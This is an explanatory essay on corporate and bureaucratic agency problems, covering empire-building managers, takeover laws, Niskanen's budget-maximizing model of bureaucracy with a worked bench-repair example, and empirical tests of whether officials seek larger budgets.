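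Eleven firms, many of them in trouble, are too few to establish how managers generally behave. The cost to owners is also uncertain. After three years, the median firm was worth 31 million dollars less than if it had put its investment spending into an account earning 10 percent. This estimate assumes the firm would have kept its value without the spending. If it would otherwise have become worthless, the median loss is close to zero.

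### Do cash-rich firms make bad acquisitions?

Jensen predicted that firms with plenty of free cash flow would make the worst acquisitions. Jarrad Harford tested this in *Corporate Cash Reserves and Acquisitions* (1999) with a much larger sample. Cash-rich firms were more likely than others to try to buy companies, and more likely to buy outside their own industry. When they announced a bid, their market value fell by about seven cents for every dollar of excess cash they held.

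Empire-building can hurt a firm's owners and still move assets to people who use them better. Suppose a firm pays 130 million dollars for a company that the market values at 100 million, and then makes it 20 million dollars more valuable. The buyer's shareholders lose 10 million and the seller's gain 30 million. Stulz reports that this is roughly the usual pattern. Some buyers have lost their own shareholders enormous sums, but the two groups of shareholders together generally gain.

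Whether managers benefit from acquisitions because their companies grow is less clear. Chicago Booth's *Building an Empire* describes research by Christopher Avery, Judith Chevalier and Scott Schaefer, who found that higher pay was not necessarily the main reward. Chief executives who made acquisitions were more likely to be invited to join other companies' boards, which suggests that status matters. *The Labor Market Consequences of Acquisitions*, which uses Swedish administrative records, examines deals in which the buyer's chief executive already sat on the target's board. These deals raised the buyer's profits and its chief executive's pay without raising total revenue or employment. Much of the gain came from cutting workers' wages.

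### The quiet life

If managers want to expand and only the fear of a takeover stops them, they should expand when that fear goes away. Bertrand and Mullainathan tested this with "business combination" laws, which many American states passed in the 1980s. Under these laws, a hostile buyer had to wait three to five years before merging with its target or selling the target's assets, unless the target's board had agreed in advance. Buyers often relied on such sales to repay the money they borrowed for the takeover.

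The laws protected firms according to where they were incorporated, not where they operated. One factory in a New York town could belong to a Delaware corporation and another to a California corporation. When Delaware passed its law in 1988, only the first factory's managers gained protection, although both factories faced the same local economy. Bertrand and Mullainathan made such comparisons using records of American manufacturing plants from 1976 to 1995.

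Protected firms closed fewer plants and opened fewer new ones. The laws lowered the annual closure rate by roughly 2 percentage points, from an average of about 9 percent, and the opening rate by about 2 points, from nearly 7 percent. The two effects canceled out, leaving no clear change in the firms' size or capital spending. Production workers' wages rose by about 1 percent and white-collar wages by about 4 percent, while productivity and profitability fell.

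These managers seem to be avoiding unpleasant work rather than building empires. Closing a plant means layoffs and arguments with unions, and opening one means finding a good project and perhaps upsetting colleagues. Paying higher wages may help them avoid conflict with the staff.

One result does fit empire-building. Employment in head offices and similar establishments rose by around 10 percent, as Williamson's theory would predict. The evidence for this rise is weaker, because the office records covered only four separate years and didn't give the offices' locations.

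Aggarwal and Samwick (1999), in *Empire-Builders and Shirkers*, reached a similar conclusion by studying managers' incentives. If managers overinvest because they enjoy it, tying their rewards more closely to the firm's performance should make them invest less. Instead, managers with stronger incentives invested more and their firms performed better, as we would expect if managers find investment a burden.

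Bertrand and Mullainathan suggest that their results may differ from those of acquisition studies because the managers in those studies are mostly ones who like making acquisitions, while the plant records reflect the average manager.

However, the takeover laws may not have freed managers much. Baker (2023), in *State Antitakeover Provisions Don't Actually Do Much*, applied newer statistical methods to this research and found little evidence that the laws reliably changed what firms did. Boards already had a stronger defense, the "poison pill", which lets a company dilute a hostile buyer's stake by issuing rights to all its other shareholders. Karpoff and Wittry (2018), in *Institutional and Legal Context in Natural Experiments*, argue that a law's effect depends on court decisions and on the defenses a firm already has, though they think the laws added some protection. If the laws changed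 little, the fact that firms didn't expand after them is weak evidence about what unrestrained managers would do.

### How owners limit expansion

The simplest way to restrain managers is to pay out the firm's cash as dividends. DeAngelo, DeAngelo and Stulz report in *Dividend Policy, Agency Costs, and Earned Equity* that the 25 largest long-standing dividend payers of 2002 would have held $1.8 trillion in cash, instead of $160 billion, if they had never paid dividends. But dividends are a weak commitment, because managers can cut them later and risk only a fall in the share price.

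Jensen preferred debt because lenders can take a firm to court. Suppose the firm with 100 million dollars of free cash flow a year borrows a billion at 8 percent and gives the money to its shareholders. It now owes 80 million a year in interest, so its managers have only 20 million to spend as they like. When companies in the studies Jensen reviewed offered debt in exchange for their common stock, their share prices rose an average of 21.9 percent in two days. Lower taxes explain some of the rise, because firms can deduct interest.

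The same debt can ruin a well-run firm if a recession cuts its free cash flow to 60 million, which is too little to cover the interest. *Playing It Safe* (2014) points out that debt also exposes managers to more risk, which can worsen their conflict with shareholders if they are already too cautious. Debt is therefore a better remedy for empire-building than for the quiet life.

Takeovers restrain managers partly through the threat of one. Phillips, Unocal and Arco reorganized in the 1980s, the first two under threat of takeover, and their shareholders gained between 20 and 35 percent. The threat can also backfire, as it may have at the windfall firms, where buying another business was a way to avoid becoming a target. By 1993, Jensen thought that state laws and the collapse of the investment bank Drexel Burnham Lambert had weakened takeovers as a check on managers.

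Companies have since become much more willing to return money to shareholders. *Why Are Corporate Payouts So High in the 2000s?* (Kahle and Stulz, 2020) finds that yearly payouts by American public industrial firms, adjusted for inflation, were more than three times as large in 2000–2019 as in 1971–1999. Higher income accounts for 37 percent of the increase, and a greater willingness to pay out income accounts for the rest. Not all of this is spare cash. *Financing Payouts* (Farre-Mensa, Michaely and Schmalz, 2024) shows that 43 percent of the firms that make payouts also raise capital in the same year. Most of that capital is debt, so these firms are partly doing what Jensen recommended.

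### Personal aims or inherited rules?

Some pressure to grow comes from rules that a manager inherits. Jensen noted that firms tend to reward middle managers with promotions instead of yearly bonuses, and promotions require vacancies. If a firm has 20 senior managers who each stay for 20 years, one senior job opens each year. If the firm adds 10 percent more senior jobs in a year, three people can be promoted that year instead of one. Whoever chose this reward system may only have wanted to encourage good work, but it gives everyone hoping for promotion a reason to favor expansion.

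Other rules explicitly reward size. ECGI's *Growth-Promoting Bonuses and Mergers and Acquisitions* examines contracts that tie executives' bonuses to sales, production or market share. Most companies that use these contracts don't exclude growth from buying other firms, so an executive can earn a bonus even for a poor acquisition.

Ortín-Ángel and Salas-Fumás (2002), in *Compensation and Span of Control in Hierarchical Organizations*, find that pay also rises with the number of people a manager supervises, though less than proportionally. A significant part of the difference in pay between levels reflects managers' education and experience, so the pattern doesn't show that managers hire people to get a raise. Hierarchies can also shrink. Ewens and Giroud (2025), in *Corporate Hierarchy*, find that firms add layers of management after going public, but have fewer layers when competition is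 more threatening and remove some after adopting artificial intelligence.

A manager with no wish to build an empire may still choose the 4 percent project. *max EPS Payout Policy* analyzes managers who try to maximize earnings per share. Suppose the firm earns 100 million dollars a year and has 100 million shares, each priced at 30 dollars. Spending 100 million dollars on buybacks would raise earnings per share from $1.00 to about $1.034. Spending it on the new division would raise them to $1.04, so a manager who maximizes earnings per share builds the division, even though the owners could earn 8 percent elsewhere.

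Inheriting a rule is different from acting out of habit, though. A department head who hires ten unnecessary people to reach a higher pay grade is planning, even if nobody remembers who drew up the pay scale. Habit is an even weaker explanation for the windfall firms. Few companies have a standard procedure for winning a large lawsuit, because it happens so rarely, and several of the firms' managers used the money to buy out the shareholders best placed to remove them.

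## What does the budget-maximizing model of bureaucracy claim?

Niskanen's 1968 formal model predicts that a government bureau will do far more work than a competitive industry would in its place, and that some bureaus will also waste money. The model is based on a difference between bureaus and businesses. A boat builder who wants the highest possible sales has to stop expanding when profits fall too low for the owners. The head of a bureau has no owners to satisfy, so the bureau can expand until its budget no longer covers its costs.

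The model doesn't assume that officials are worse than other people. Niskanen (1996) recalls in *A Reassessment* that some of his best friends were civil servants and that they seemed much like people in business. He thought any difference in their behavior came from the incentives and limits they worked under.

### An offer to take or leave

The model assumes that pay, power and the other things officials want rise with the total budget, so the head of a bureau seeks the largest budget the sponsor will grant. The only limit is that the budget must cover the minimum cost of the work the bureau has promised.

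The model also depends on bureaus selling a whole program to their sponsor for one sum. The sponsor can't stop buying when another item isn't worth its price, as a shop's customers can. Niskanen, who credits this insight to the economist Gordon Tullock, argued that a bureau therefore has the power of a monopolist who tells customers to take everything or get nothing.

Such an offer works best if the sponsor doesn't know the least the work could cost. Niskanen (1968) says only that a wasteful bureau has no incentive to find out or reveal its lowest possible cost. In *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*, Miller and Moe (1983) restate the model to say explicitly that the head of the bureau knows the costs but the legislature does not.

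### Where the surplus goes

Niskanen illustrated the model with numbers that have no units. Suppose they are dollars and the bureau is a small city office that repairs park benches. If the office repairs $Q$ benches a year, one more repair is worth $200 - Q$ dollars to the city council. The first repair is worth almost 200 dollars, the hundredth is worth 100, and the two-hundredth is worth nothing. The average cost of a repair is $75 + 0.25Q$ dollars, which rises with output because the office must raise wages to attract more carpenters. At 100 benches, the average is 100 dollars.

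In general, let the value of one more unit be $a - bQ$ and the average cost be $c + dQ$. The most the sponsor would pay for the whole program, $B$, and the least it could cost, $TC$, are

$$B = aQ - \tfrac{b}{2}Q^2, \qquad TC = cQ + dQ^2.$$

The office wants the largest $B$ that still covers $TC$. Setting the two equal gives

$$Q = \frac{2(a-c)}{b+2d} = \frac{2(200-75)}{1+0.5} \approx 166.7.$$

The office therefore repairs about 167 benches on a budget of 19,444 dollars. A competitive industry would repair 100, because at that number customers would pay exactly what a repair costs. A private monopoly would repair only 50 and charge 150 dollars for each.

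| | Monopoly | Competitive industry | Bureau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benches repaired | 50 | 100 | 166.7 |
| Total spending (dollars) | 7,500 | 10,000 | 19,444 |
| Profit | 3,125 | 0 | 0 |
| Gain to buyers | 1,250 | 5,000 | 0 |
| Gain to suppliers | 313 | 1,250 | 3,472 |

The gain to buyers is what the repairs are worth to them minus what they pay. With the bureau, this gain disappears. Each of the first 83 repairs is worth more to the council than it adds to the cost, for a total gain of 5,208 dollars. Each of the next 83 adds more to the cost than it is worth, and together these losses cancel that gain. The last bench is worth 33 dollars and adds 158 dollars to the cost.

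The office repairs too many benches, but an auditor would find nothing wrong, because nobody could repair 167 benches for less. The carpenters and other suppliers gain almost three times as much as they would from a competitive industry, so Niskanen expected suppliers to be among a bureau's strongest supporters.

If the council knew the real costs, it would ask for 83 repairs, pay 7,986 dollars and keep the whole surplus of 5,208 dollars. The economist David Friedman explains in *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets* that a bureau can prevent this by exaggerating the cost of every smaller program until none seems worth having. The head of the bench office would have to claim that 83 repairs cost more than the 13,194 dollars they are worth to the council.

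### When a bureau starts to waste money

Now suppose that a report on bench injuries leads the council to value the first repair at almost 400 dollars and the four-hundredth at nothing. The office can now get 80,000 dollars for 400 repairs. It has no reason to offer more repairs, since another would add nothing to its budget. The 400 repairs can be done for 70,000 dollars, leaving 10,000 that the office might spend on unnecessary staff.

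Niskanen's model thus has two regions. In what he called the budget-constrained region, the bureau runs out of money while more work would still be worth something to the sponsor. Output is too high, but the bureau produces it as cheaply as possible. In the demand-constrained region, the bureau stops at $Q = a/b$, where more work would be worth nothing to the sponsor, and it wastes part of its budget. With these costs, the bureau moves from the first region to the second when the value of the first repair exceeds $2bc/(b-2d) = 300$ dollars.

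| Value of the first repair | Benches repaired | Budget (dollars) | Least cost | Waste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 166.7 | 19,444 | 19,444 | 0 |
| 250 | 233.3 | 31,111 | 31,111 | 0 |
| 300 | 300 | 45,000 | 45,000 | 0 |
| 350 | 350 | 61,250 | 56,875 | 4,375 |
| 400 | 400 | 80,000 | 70,000 | 10,000 |

The two regimes give officials different reasons to care about costs. Suppose that a new varnish saves 25 dollars a bench. When the first repair is worth 200 dollars, the saving lets the office repair 200 benches instead of 167 and raises its budget to 20,000 dollars, so its head has a reason to look for such savings. When the first repair is worth 400 dollars, the budget stays at 80,000 dollars and the waste doubles to 20,000. Tullock had been intrigued that bureaus try to cut costs and also waste huge amounts, and Niskanen offered this as an explanation. Niskanen expected new bureaus to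 watch their costs, and older ones or those facing fast-growing demand not to.

In both regimes, the office gains if the council values its work more. If every repair becomes worth 10 dollars more, the budget rises by about 2,200 dollars when the first repair was worth 200, and by 4,050 when it was worth 400. Niskanen therefore expected officials to spend a lot of time promoting their work, with help from their suppliers.

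Promotion can also increase the office's budget when it makes the work seem essential. Suppose the council comes to value the first repair at 300 dollars, but each further repair is worth 2 dollars less than the one before, rather than 1 dollar less. A competitive industry would still repair 100 benches for 10,000 dollars. The office would repair 150, fewer than before, on a larger budget of 22,500 dollars, of which 5,625 would be waste. Niskanen thought this might explain why officials appeal to public "need" or military "requirement" without regard to cost.

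Promotion matters all the more because the rest of the model doesn't explain growth. Conybeare (1984) points out in *Bureaucracy, Monopoly, and Competition* that it explains how large a budget will be, not how fast it will rise. If the council's wishes, the office's costs and the balance of power between council and office stay the same, the bench office will receive 19,444 dollars every year. When demand rises, a bureau with constant costs per unit adds twice as much output as a competitive industry would.

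### Would an official rather have a large budget or a free one?

David Friedman doubts that officials want the largest total budget. He imagines two officials, Abe and Bernie. Abe has a budget of 10 million dollars but must spend 9.9 million on paper for tax forms, which leaves 100,000 dollars for himself, a secretary and office rent. Bernie has only 1 million dollars but doesn't have to do anything. Most people would rather be Bernie. Friedman suggests that officials instead maximize the difference between their budget and the least cost of what they have agreed to produce.

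In *Toward a general theory of managerial discretion* (1974), Jean-Luc Migué and Gérard Bélanger had already built a theory around this difference, which economists call the discretionary budget. The discretionary budget resembles a private firm's free cash flow. Officials can't legally keep this money for themselves, but they can spend it on extra staff, equipment or more comfortable offices. Niskanen at first underrated the idea and apologized for this in a footnote to *Bureaucrats and Politicians* (1975).

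An official who cares only about the discretionary budget would repair 83 benches, because that number gives the largest gap between what the council would pay and what the work costs. The council would get the number of repairs it would have chosen if it knew the costs, but it would pay 13,194 dollars for work that could be done for 7,986.

Many officials presumably want both things: more benches in good repair and more money to spend freely. In Niskanen's 1975 version, an official's satisfaction depends on $Q^{\beta}(B-TC)^{\gamma}$, where $\beta$ is the weight on output and $\gamma$ the weight on the discretionary budget. As long as the bureau has not reached the point where more work is worth nothing to the sponsor, the official's preferred output is

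$$Q = \frac{\beta+\gamma}{\beta+2\gamma}\cdot\frac{2(a-c)}{b+2d}.$$

| What the official values | Benches repaired | Budget (dollars) | Least cost | Discretionary budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only output | 166.7 | 19,444 | 19,444 | 0 |
| Both equally | 111.1 | 16,049 | 11,420 | 4,630 |
| Only the discretionary budget | 83.3 | 13,194 | 7,986 | 5,208 |

An official who most wants money to spend freely thus asks for a budget about a third smaller than Niskanen first predicted. A small bureau may serve its head's interests very well, so a budget's size is a poor guide to how much freedom it gives an official.

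By 1996 Niskanen considered his original framework incomplete and in an important sense wrong, and thought the discretionary budget better described what officials want. He had doubts even while writing his 1971 book, because he saw inefficiency in bureaus generally, but his model predicted it only where demand was high. He suspected that his years as a defense analyst had misled him, because military officers can win promotion only within their own service, which gives them an unusually strong reason to enlarge its budget.

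Niskanen kept the original model as a special case. It fits officials who are devoted to what their bureau produces, whom the economist Anthony Downs called "zealots". They would rather repair another bench than furnish an office. Niskanen thought zealots usually lose to colleagues and politicians who want to spend the money on other things.

The example of Abe and Bernie may understate the value of a large budget, because spending that an official can't divert can still bring influence. Abe has no choice about how to spend the 9.9 million dollars, but if he could choose which company supplied the paper, he would have patronage to offer. The head of a large tax program may also have more influence in government than somebody with no duties.

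### What if the council bargains?

In both versions of the theory so far, the council accepts any offer that leaves it no worse off than it would be without repairs. Miller and Moe find this odd because the legislature doesn't try to gain from the deal and tells the official what it would pay for each level of output.

The outcome depends heavily on what happens if the council refuses the office's offer. Suppose refusal leaves in place last year's program of 100 repairs for 10,000 dollars, which is worth 5,000 dollars more to the council than it costs. The office now has to make an offer at least as good, and it can't do so with more than 100 repairs and still cover its costs, so it can no longer expand the program from 100 benches to 167.

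Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal studied a similar situation, in which voters choose between a proposed level of spending and a fixed fallback. According to Conybeare, they found that spending exceeds the competitive level, particularly when the fallback is below what the typical voter wants. Miller and Moe think school boards' tax proposals are probably the most realistic application of Niskanen's model, because the electorate is large and fairly passive and the board decides what goes on the ballot.

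A competing supplier also improves the council's position. If a contractor offered to repair any number of benches for 110 dollars each, the council could buy 90 repairs and come out 4,050 dollars ahead. To beat that offer, the office would have to cut its program to about 123 benches. For this reason, Niskanen wanted bureaus to compete and criticized reformers who merged bureaus that did similar work.

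The council could also refuse to buy the program as a package. In a 1973 review of Niskanen's book, the economist Earl Thompson proposed that a sponsor pay the same price for every unit, equal to the value of the last one. If the office offered 167 repairs, the council would pay 33 dollars for each, or about 5,600 dollars in all, far too little to cover the cost. The office would have to cut back to 100 repairs, at 100 dollars each.

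Miller and Moe's own model uses a flat price per repair. In one version, the committee in charge first reveals how many repairs it would buy at each price, and the head of the office then sets the price. At 120 dollars the committee would buy 80 repairs, for a budget of 9,600 dollars. At 100 dollars it would buy 100, for a budget of 10,000 dollars, the largest the office can get. A lower price would not cover the office's costs.

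In the other version, the committee hides what it would pay. The office must first state how many benches it would repair at each possible price. An official who wants the largest budget will promise as many as each price can cover, for example 60 at 90 dollars or 100 at 100 dollars. The official's wish for a large budget now helps the council, because the committee can learn the true cost from these promises. The committee then orders 83 repairs at about 96 dollars each.

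A private contractor in the same position would maximize profit instead and promise fewer repairs. With Niskanen's numbers, the contractor would repair 50 benches if the committee revealed its wishes and about 63 if the committee hid them. Miller and Moe therefore disagreed with Niskanen's suggestion that governments hire private firms to do bureaus' work, at least where the committee shares the views of the whole legislature.

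Conybeare objects that Miller and Moe judge these results against the wrong standard. They treat 83 repairs as the best number for society, but a competitive industry would supply 100. The numbers differ because hiring more carpenters raises the pay of those already at work, which is a cost to the council but a gain to the carpenters.

Niskanen's result reappears in Miller and Moe's model if the committee wants much more than the rest of the legislature. Suppose the council has three equal groups, each paying a third of the cost. The group that most wants repairs controls the committee and needs the middle group's votes. If the middle group contributes a third of the total value the council puts on the first repair, it will accept up to 167 repairs. If it contributes only a fifth, it will accept no more than 60, and the city gets too few. In both cases the committee and the head of the office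 want more repairs, and the way the legislature is organized determines how many they get.

Legislators can also investigate a bureau's costs, for instance by setting up a second bureau to do the same work or buying information from junior staff. Albert Breton and Ronald Wintrobe argued that legislators will stop when another dollar spent on monitoring saves no more than a dollar, so some waste will remain.

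Niskanen thought legislators would do even less, because each receives only a small share of what monitoring saves. If one of nine council members finds 9,000 dollars of waste, that member's district saves only about 1,000. In Niskanen's later view, legislators use the threat of closer scrutiny to claim part of the discretionary budget, for example by having the bureau place jobs and contracts where they want them. The bureau and the legislators may argue over how to spend the surplus, but neither has much reason to get rid of it.

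### How much does the official have to work out?

Niskanen's model and Miller and Moe's both require the official to optimize directly. In Niskanen's, the head of the bench office must know what the council would pay for any number of repairs and what that number would cost, and then find the largest program the council would still accept. The official may also have to persuade the council that every smaller program is a bad buy. In Miller and Moe's, the official must also predict how the committee will respond to each price.

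The committee needs far less foresight. Miller and Moe point out that a flat price per repair limits what the official can claim even if legislators adopted it by accident or keep to it out of habit. The rule can therefore protect the council even if no one on it realizes this.

Habit could play a similar part in the bureau. Suppose the bench office repairs 100 benches, and its staff, like their predecessors, ask every year for enough money to repair 10% more. The council approves any program that is worth at least what it costs, without asking about smaller ones. After five years, the office is repairing 161 benches for about $18,600. The council refuses the next request, for 177 benches, because the repairs would cost more than they are worth, so the office continues to repair 161. This is within six benches of Niskanen's prediction, although nobody in the office has worked out what the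 council would pay.

A wasteful bureau could manage with even less knowledge, because its staff don't need to know the minimum cost of their work. They only have to keep asking for more money until the council refuses, and then spend whatever they receive.

Niskanen's theory describes what officials want and what they can get, but not how a practice like this might take hold. As an account of how officials think, it describes direct optimization. It could describe an amortized strategy only if officials inherited a practice that maximized their budget without their having to work out how, like the bench office's habit of asking for a tenth more.

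## Do officials actually maximize their budgets?

Niskanen's theory holds that officials want larger budgets, ask for them, and get them. Any of these three claims can be true without the others. The head of the bench office might want more money but not ask for it, for fear of an audit. A successor who doesn't want more might still request an extra ten percent because the staff expect it. The council might refuse the request, or it might raise the office's budget without being asked because the city has built new parks.

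### What officials say they want

Dolan (2002), in *The Budget‐Minimizing Bureaucrat?*, used surveys and interviews from 1996 and 1997 to compare the spending preferences of the American public with those of the Senior Executive Service, the top career managers of the federal government. The executives wanted more spending than the public did on only two of fifteen programs, the environment and foreign aid, according to the magazine Government Executive. Forty-seven percent of the public wanted more spending on Social Security, but fewer than 10 percent of the executives did.

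The executives didn't seem to favor their own agencies either. Those at the Department of Health and Human Services wanted less spending than the public did on health care, child care and AIDS research, all of which their department handled. They thought public schools, which it didn't handle, deserved an increase more than those three areas did.

Dolan cautions that the executives knew more than the public about current spending and what was politically possible. People also tend to call the government wasteful while asking for more of most things it does. An executive who wants 5 percent more for a program still wants growth, even if the public wants 20 percent more. The executives' answers about their own agencies are better evidence against self-interest than the comparison with the public.

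State officials also vary in whether they want larger budgets. In *From Maximizing to Minimizing*, Arapis and Bowling (2020) analyzed eight surveys of the heads of American state agencies, with about 9,500 responses between 1974 and 2008. A notable number of these officials wanted no increase in either their agency's budget or the state's. Governors, client groups, state budget rules and state finances helped explain which officials felt this way. Arapis and Bowling call them "budget minimizers", although wanting no increase is different from wanting the smallest possible budget. They also note that officials may request more or less than they want.

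Another weakness of surveys is that officials' stated priorities may not match their choices. In an experiment by Tukiainen, Blesse and colleagues (2024), *What are the priorities of bureaucrats?*, 933 Finnish and German procurement officials chose between pairs of hypothetical purchases that varied randomly in price, quality, number of bids, the supplier's record, the risk of a lawsuit and whether the supplier was local. When asked directly, the officials said they cared most about quality, but their choices depended most on avoiding suppliers who had performed badly before. An unexpectedly high price put them off about two-thirds as much, and they cared more about avoiding high prices than about finding low ones.

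These officials seem to care more about avoiding trouble than about gaining something. We can't tell from this whether they would like a larger budget, because their office's budget was not one of the six features. Even an official who wanted as much money as possible to spend as they chose would have reason to avoid overpaying a supplier.

In *The Policy Preferences of Senior Civil Servants*, Naseer, Mehmood and colleagues (2025) asked nearly 1,000 senior Pakistani officials to divide an imaginary budget. Each official picked two priorities from a list of nine that included education, health, and law and order, then split the money between them several times as the cost of each changed. About 81 percent treated their priorities as complements. If education became cheaper, for example, they moved some of its share to the other priority so that neither fell far behind.

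Police officials tended to choose law and order, which may be because officials favor their own service or because people who care about crime join the police. Since the sum was fixed, the experiment can show how officials would divide money but not whether they want more of it. The researchers also acknowledge that the choices were hypothetical and hard to connect with real decisions.

### School budgets and the threat of closure

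American school districts provide better evidence about what officials ask for and get. In many districts, officials have to propose a budget and put it to a vote, so researchers can compare the request with the result.

In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) assumed that the "setter", the person who writes the proposal, wants the largest budget voters will accept. They thought this assumption suited school referenda particularly well because the setter is usually a professional with a stake in the outcome, such as a school superintendent. If voters reject the proposal, a fallback set by law takes effect.

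Suppose that the median voter, who has as many people wanting more spending as wanting less, would like to spend 1,000 dollars per student and dislikes overspending and underspending equally. If $m$ is this voter's preferred amount and $R$ is a lower fallback, the largest budget that can pass is

$$E = m + (m - R) = 2m - R.$$

| Fallback per student | Largest budget that can pass |
|---|---|
| $0 | $2,000 |
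| $400 | $1,600 |
| $800 | $1,200 |
| $1,000 | $1,000 |

A superintendent who wanted to give voters what they preferred would propose 1,000 dollars whatever the fallback. But a bad fallback helps a superintendent who wants the largest possible budget, because voters will accept a lot of overspending to avoid it.

Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, tested the theory on 111 Oregon districts that held budget votes in 1971. In many Oregon districts the fallback was too low to run the schools, and a few had closed their schools for months after voters rejected a budget. The researchers estimated that a district needed a fallback of about $211 per student to keep its schools open. Proposals were about 14 percent higher in districts just below that line than in districts just above it, which suggests the threat of closure helped setters get more.

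In districts above the line, a fallback 10 percent higher was associated with a proposal about 2 percent higher, whereas the simple formula predicts a lower one. This doesn't refute Romer and Rosenthal's theory, which makes no clear prediction for these districts when setters are unsure who will vote. But it means the main evidence that setters exploited a bad fallback comes from the districts at risk of closure.

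State aid to schools averaged 229 dollars per student, but voters also behaved almost as if it didn't exist. An extra dollar of aid raised spending by about a dollar and didn't reduce local taxes. A superintendent could have exploited the voters' ignorance on purpose, but one who simply added the aid to the usual local request would have got the same result.

Voters approved the first proposal in 69 of the districts. Romer and Rosenthal (1979), in *Bureaucrats Versus Voters*, had predicted that setters who are allowed several attempts would start high and then lower their request. Yet of the 42 districts where the first proposal failed, 16 proposed the same budget again, three asked for slightly more, and only ten cut their request by more than 2 percent. Ladha and colleagues found no clear sign that setters learned from their defeats, but so few districts held repeat votes that the researchers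 could have missed it. All 42 districts eventually passed a budget, 25 of them on the second try.

This resembles the parks officer's habit of asking for ten percent whatever the council has just announced. But repeating a request can also be shrewd. In one Michigan district, voters rejected a school budget and then passed the identical budget in a second election, apparently because more women with school-age children turned out. Oregon's setters may have expected the same thing as closure came nearer. We can't tell from their proposals and the vote counts whether they persisted out of habit or as a deliberate strategy.

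In 1987 Oregon changed the fallback so that, for the next few years, a district whose voters rejected a budget could still spend at least as much as it had the year before. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal (2017), in *The twilight of the setter?*, find that this "safety net" sharply limited setters' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback. Superintendents presumably wanted as much money as before, so the finding is good evidence that what officials get depends heavily on the rules. In the model, the new rule also protects past gains, because a district that had already won 1,600 dollars per student could keep spending that much, although inflation would reduce its value.

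Setters may also differ in how hard they try to maximize their budgets. In *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions*, Romer, Rosenthal and Munley (1987) studied 544 New York school districts outside the cities, where voters turned down 142 budgets at the first vote in 1975–76. Large districts seemed to behave more like budget maximizers, while proposals in small ones were closer to what the median voter wanted. The researchers note that a district's size could also reflect differences in what its voters want. In *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending*, Stevens and Mason (1996) found that spending in Oregon between 1981 and 1986 depended on both the median voter's characteristics and decisions by school boards and administrators.

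A department that negotiates with the same committee every year has much less power to make a take-it-or-leave-it offer than an agency whose proposal goes to a referendum, where voters can't bargain over it.

### Prices, growth and cuts

Niskanen's model also predicts how a bureau's total spending responds to costs. In the bench office, a cheaper varnish either raised the budget or left it unchanged. Demand for repairs would therefore look elastic to an economist who saw only prices and quantities, meaning that spending doesn't fall when the price does. The model limits how a bureau's demand for workers can respond to their wages, too. Estimates available by 1981 supported neither prediction. This is evidence against the model as a whole, but officials may still want the largest budget and be held back by a sponsor that bargains harder than Niskanen assumed.

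Some economists looked for the influence of officials in the growth of government. *Bureaucrats and Budgetary Outcomes* (Kiewiet, 1991) cites a 1977 estimate by Thomas Borcherding, based on changes in income, wealth and population, that rising public demand accounts for only about half of the growth in the public sector. The other half includes everything the calculation left out, such as pressure from interest groups, so it can't be attributed to officials alone.

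Kiewiet's review appeared in *The Budget-Maximizing Bureaucrat* (1991), a collection edited by André Blais and Stéphane Dion. Citing this collection, Shaw writes in *Shaping Bureaucratic Reform Down-Under* that studies failed to confirm that government departments employ more staff and use larger budgets over time, and that in many countries the opposite had happened. But Conybeare pointed out that Niskanen's model predicts the size of a budget, not its growth, so a bureau could have the largest budget its sponsor would accept and still shrink if the sponsor came to value its work less.

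The cuts are harder to reconcile with the theory where senior officials supported them.

### Why top officials might give budgets away

The British political scientist Patrick Dunleavy argued that economists had been too vague about what officials want and what a "budget" is. In *Bureaucrats, Budgets and the Growth of the State* (1985), he objected that Niskanen mostly explains officials' behavior by the money a bureau itself spends, but explains the growth of government by the much larger sums that pass through the bureau.

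Dunleavy therefore separated several kinds of budget. The core budget pays for the agency's own operations, such as salaries and rent. The bureau budget adds money that the agency pays to people and firms outside government, including welfare benefits and contracts. The program budget also adds money that the agency hands to other public bodies to spend. In a hypothetical housing ministry, they might look like this:

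| Budget | What it adds | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Core | $20 million for staff and offices | $20 million |
| Bureau | $180 million for builders and tenants | $200 million |
| Program | $800 million in grants to cities | $1 billion |

If the grants to cities rise by a tenth, the program budget grows by 80 million dollars, but the ministry's officials get no extra staff or pay. This also affects how we read Dolan's survey. An executive could oppose an increase in Social Security spending without giving up much personally, because most of the money would go to pensioners.

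Campaigning for a larger budget also takes effort, and everyone in the bureau shares the benefits whether or not they helped. If $G$ is what an official would gain from the increase, $p$ the chance that this official's effort makes the difference, and $C$ the cost of the effort, campaigning is worthwhile only if

$$pG > C.$$

Suppose the effort of campaigning for a larger budget is equivalent to losing 400 dollars. A junior official might gain 5,000 dollars through promotion but have a one-in-a-thousand chance of affecting the outcome, so the expected gain is 5 dollars. The head of the bureau might have a 50 percent chance but gain only 500 dollars, because there is no higher post to reach, so the expected gain is 250 dollars. Both expected gains are below 400 dollars, so neither official has a good enough reason to campaign.

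Dunleavy argues that top officials care more about the kind of work they do than about the size of their budgets. They like varied, high-status work, such as advising ministers, in small units close to the center of government. They would therefore rather reshape their bureau than enlarge it, for example by reorganizing it or handing its routine services to another agency. Dunleavy calls this bureau-shaping. It implies that senior officials may welcome a large cut to the bureau or program budget if it rids them of work they dislike.

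### The British agencies

In 1988 the British government began moving services out of its departments into separate "Next Steps" agencies, each under its own chief executive. If Dunleavy was right that senior officials prefer policy work to management, they should have encouraged the change and ended up with less to manage.

Marsh, Smith and Richards (2000), in *Bureaucrats, Politicians and Reform in Whitehall*, tested these predictions by interviewing 77 retired and serving senior officials from four departments. None of them thought the reform had originated in the civil service. Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher backed the reform, and Peter Kemp, the official in charge of it, used that backing to push it through.

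Departments responded in different ways. Officials at the Department of Social Security recalled first asking whether a token gesture would satisfy the minister, which one called "the usual Whitehall reaction", and then deciding to do something big. Some Home Office officials opposed turning the Prison Service into an agency, partly because they would lose the chance to work there. Marsh and colleagues found that many officials thought they had a duty to accept changes that an elected government was determined to make, even if they disagreed.

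The result was nearly the opposite of what Dunleavy's model predicts. Over 80 percent of the officials thought that permanent secretaries, the civil servants who head departments, had more management to do than before, and none thought that the secretaries' policy role had grown. One permanent secretary went from spending about half of their time on policy to less than 30 percent, and welcomed the change. Much of the policy work went to officials several ranks lower. A later reorganization removed 59 senior posts at the Department of Trade and Industry, 27 percent of the total, in two years.

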